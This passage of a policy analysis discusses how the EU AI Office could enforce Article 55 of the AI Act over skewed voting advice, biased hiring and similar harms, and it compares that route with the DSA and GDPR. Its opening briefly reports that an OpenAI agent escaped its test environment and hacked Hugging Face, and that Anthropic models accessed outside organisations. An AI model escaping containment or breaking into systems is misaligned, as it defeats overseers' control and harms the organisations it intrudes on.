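The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic concern two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models gained access to three outside organisations. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that both companies had told the Commission before disclosing the incidents publicly. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information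 Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews article, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) argues that an escaped test model may fall outside the duties altogether, based on the Act's exclusion of unreleased research models and its definition of a provider. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, replied that the law "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity".

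This dispute hardly affects sociotechnical cases. Voters, job applicants and lonely people encounter a model after its release, when nobody disputes that the Act applies. On this point, a case about voting advice would be easier to bring than one about Hugging Face.

As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have announced a formal evaluation, a corrective measure or a fine. None of its publicly known steps concerned a sociotechnical risk, though its unpublished questions about monitoring and Article 55 might. In AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen says the current risks are mainly in cybersecurity.

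Starting with cybersecurity makes sense because a break-in leaves records and a victim. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years". If the AI Office asks only about security and copyright in its first year, a provider deciding whether to study discrimination may reasonably conclude that nobody will check.

### How a provider's lawyer would attack the evidence

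The lawyer would probably begin with causation, pointing out that voters make their own choices, that other companies write the instructions for many products, and that newspapers give skewed advice too. With 15% of answers skewed, the risk model gives 900 to 9,000 misdirected votes, depending on how many people follow the advice. The lawyer would choose 900 and point out that perhaps a third of those voters would have picked the same party anyway, which leaves 600.

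Proof that a model's skewed answers caused harm matters less if the charge is that the provider failed to assess a risk, because the duty in Article 55 applies before any harm occurs. The AI Office would have to show that the skew was foreseeable and that the provider didn't examine it. Causation matters more when the Commission asks for mitigation or sets a fine, because the size of the harm then affects what is proportionate. The Commission should base its case on the rate of skewed answers, which it can measure, and present the estimate of affected votes as a range.

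The lawyer may also blame the company that built the product. The test that switches the system prompt and web search on and off addresses this by showing how much of the skew is already in the model.

Secret tests are a bigger problem because the provider can ask to see the file once the Commission has sent its preliminary findings. Under the implementing rules, the provider receives every document mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts blacked out. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see unredacted documents under strict terms, but they can't share them with the provider. The Commission can withhold its own internal papers and confidential material, but it can withhold other documents only in exceptional circumstances.

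The Commission might try to classify the test as internal, but I doubt that a court would give much weight to a score that the accused company's experts couldn't check. The Commission would do better to assume that it can't reuse any test it relies on. If the consortium writes 400 situations, the Commission can use 200 to support its case and keep the other 200 to check whether the remedy worked. The outside experts will still remember what they saw. The rules require them to report any job they take with the provider or its competitors in the following three years, but don't forbid such jobs.

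The company will also want to rerun the test. The minimum of 21 days for a reply is shorter than the 20 business days (about four weeks) that the Code suggests for most model evaluations, so the company would have a good argument for an extension, which the Commission can grant.

Under the implementing rules, the Commission must assess an expert's independence by considering whether the expert shares ownership, staff or resources with providers, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider past appointments to carry out evaluations for the Commission, which reflects a concern that an expert may depend on the regulator. None of these factors automatically disqualifies an expert. The provider can object, but its objection ends the appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the criteria.

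That is a high bar, and these rules cover only experts appointed to evaluate the model, so the lawyer might instead attack the people who wrote the test. A consortium partner could have worked for a rival chatbot company while choosing the 30 statements used for scoring. The simplest defence is to have members of the Scientific Panel review the statements and rerun the test. The AI Office should also publish its definition of a skewed answer early, or the provider will run its own test with a looser definition and report a rate of 4%.

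Finally, the lawyer may argue that skewed voting advice isn't a systemic risk, so Article 55 never required the company to study it. This is the strongest objection, because the legal meaning of "specific to high-impact capabilities" is unsettled. The Commission can cite its own list of systemic risks, which includes "threats to fundamental rights", as quoted in AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). It can also cite the negotiators' *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), but neither the list nor the letter binds a court.

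Evidence comparing the model with an older one would help more. Suppose the older model skews 20% of its answers, but only 3% of users follow them because its arguments are less convincing. The new model skews 15% of its answers, and 5% of users follow them.

| | Older model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Misdirected votes if both have 300,000 users | 1,800 | 2,250 |
| Misdirected votes if the older one has only 100,000 users | 600 | 2,250 |

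With equal numbers of users, the new model does 25% more harm, and a lawyer could plausibly argue that this increase isn't significant. If the comparison includes the difference in user numbers, the new model does almost four times as much harm. The AI Office should calculate both figures, because it doesn't know which a court would accept.

The objection is much weaker at the earlier stages. A company can't easily refuse to explain why it excluded a risk on the grounds that the risk was excluded, because compliance includes making that decision properly. Even a weak case on systemic risk can therefore support a request for information, and the answers may strengthen the case or show that there isn't one.

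### When another law is the better tool

Some harms are easier to pursue under a law that doesn't require proof of a systemic risk as the AI Act defines it. The table compares what an authority would have to show.

| Law | Who is responsible | What the authority has to show | Enforceable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | The model's provider | The provider failed to assess or reduce a systemic risk | 2 August 2026 |
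| Digital Services Act | A very large platform or search engine | It failed to assess or reduce a listed risk on its service | Already |
| AI Act, ban on sexual images made without consent | The company offering the system | The system falls under the ban | 2 December 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | The system's provider and the organisation using it | A breach of a specific duty, such as human oversight | 2 December 2027 for most |
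| GDPR | The organisation that decides how to use personal data | Unlawful or unfair use of the data | Already |

The Commission's investigation of X shows the advantages of the DSA. It opened the case in January 2026, after manipulated sexually explicit images and possible child sexual abuse material appeared on the platform in connection with the Grok chatbot, according to Help Net Security. The Commission's powers over model providers were still more than six months away, but under the DSA it could already examine how X had managed the risk of adding Grok to its platform, without asking whether the harm was specific to frontier capabilities.

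The DSA case against X can only change what X does, however. It wouldn't affect another company that used the same model to build an image app too small for the DSA. The ban on such systems covers small apps too, and it replaces a difficult question about probability and severity with a narrower one about what the system does. It also carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. Sociotechnical assessors are still useful in these cases, for example to test whether a company's new safeguards hold up when users rephrase their requests.

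For elections, the choice depends on where voters see the advice. In March 2024, the Commission used the DSA to ask Bing, Google Search, TikTok, X and other services how they were reducing risks from generative AI before that year's elections (Agence Europe, *European Commission requests additional information on generative AI and targeted advertising*). This is the closest precedent for the voting example, but it applies only where the advice appears on a very large platform or search engine.

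Biased ranking of job applicants will mostly fall under the high-risk rules once they apply, because they place duties on both the employer and the company that made the recruitment tool. Until then, an applicant can rely on existing equal-treatment law. In many cases, she would only need to present enough facts to suggest discrimination, and the employer would then have to disprove it. The consortium's tests could provide some of those facts if the AI Office published them.

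Data protection law is suited to harms that involve personal data. It applies, for example, if a chatbot company stores what users reveal about their politics and uses it to target them. It also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, such as rejecting a job application. It helps much less when a chatbot gives a voter bad advice without misusing her data. National regulators can still expose such problems, as the Dutch data protection authority did when it tested chatbots and warned voters not to rely on them.

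None of the AI Act's enforcement routes compensates the people harmed, since the fines don't go to them. The EU also shelved a plan for liability rules that would have made it easier to hold AI providers accountable for damage. According to The New Indian Express, four members of the European Parliament see this as a gap, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the AI Act.

Article 55 is the best tool when a fault in the model appears in many products. If ten recruitment tools and a dozen chatbots inherit the same bias from a model, an authority using the other laws would have to pursue each company separately, and none of those companies could retrain the model.
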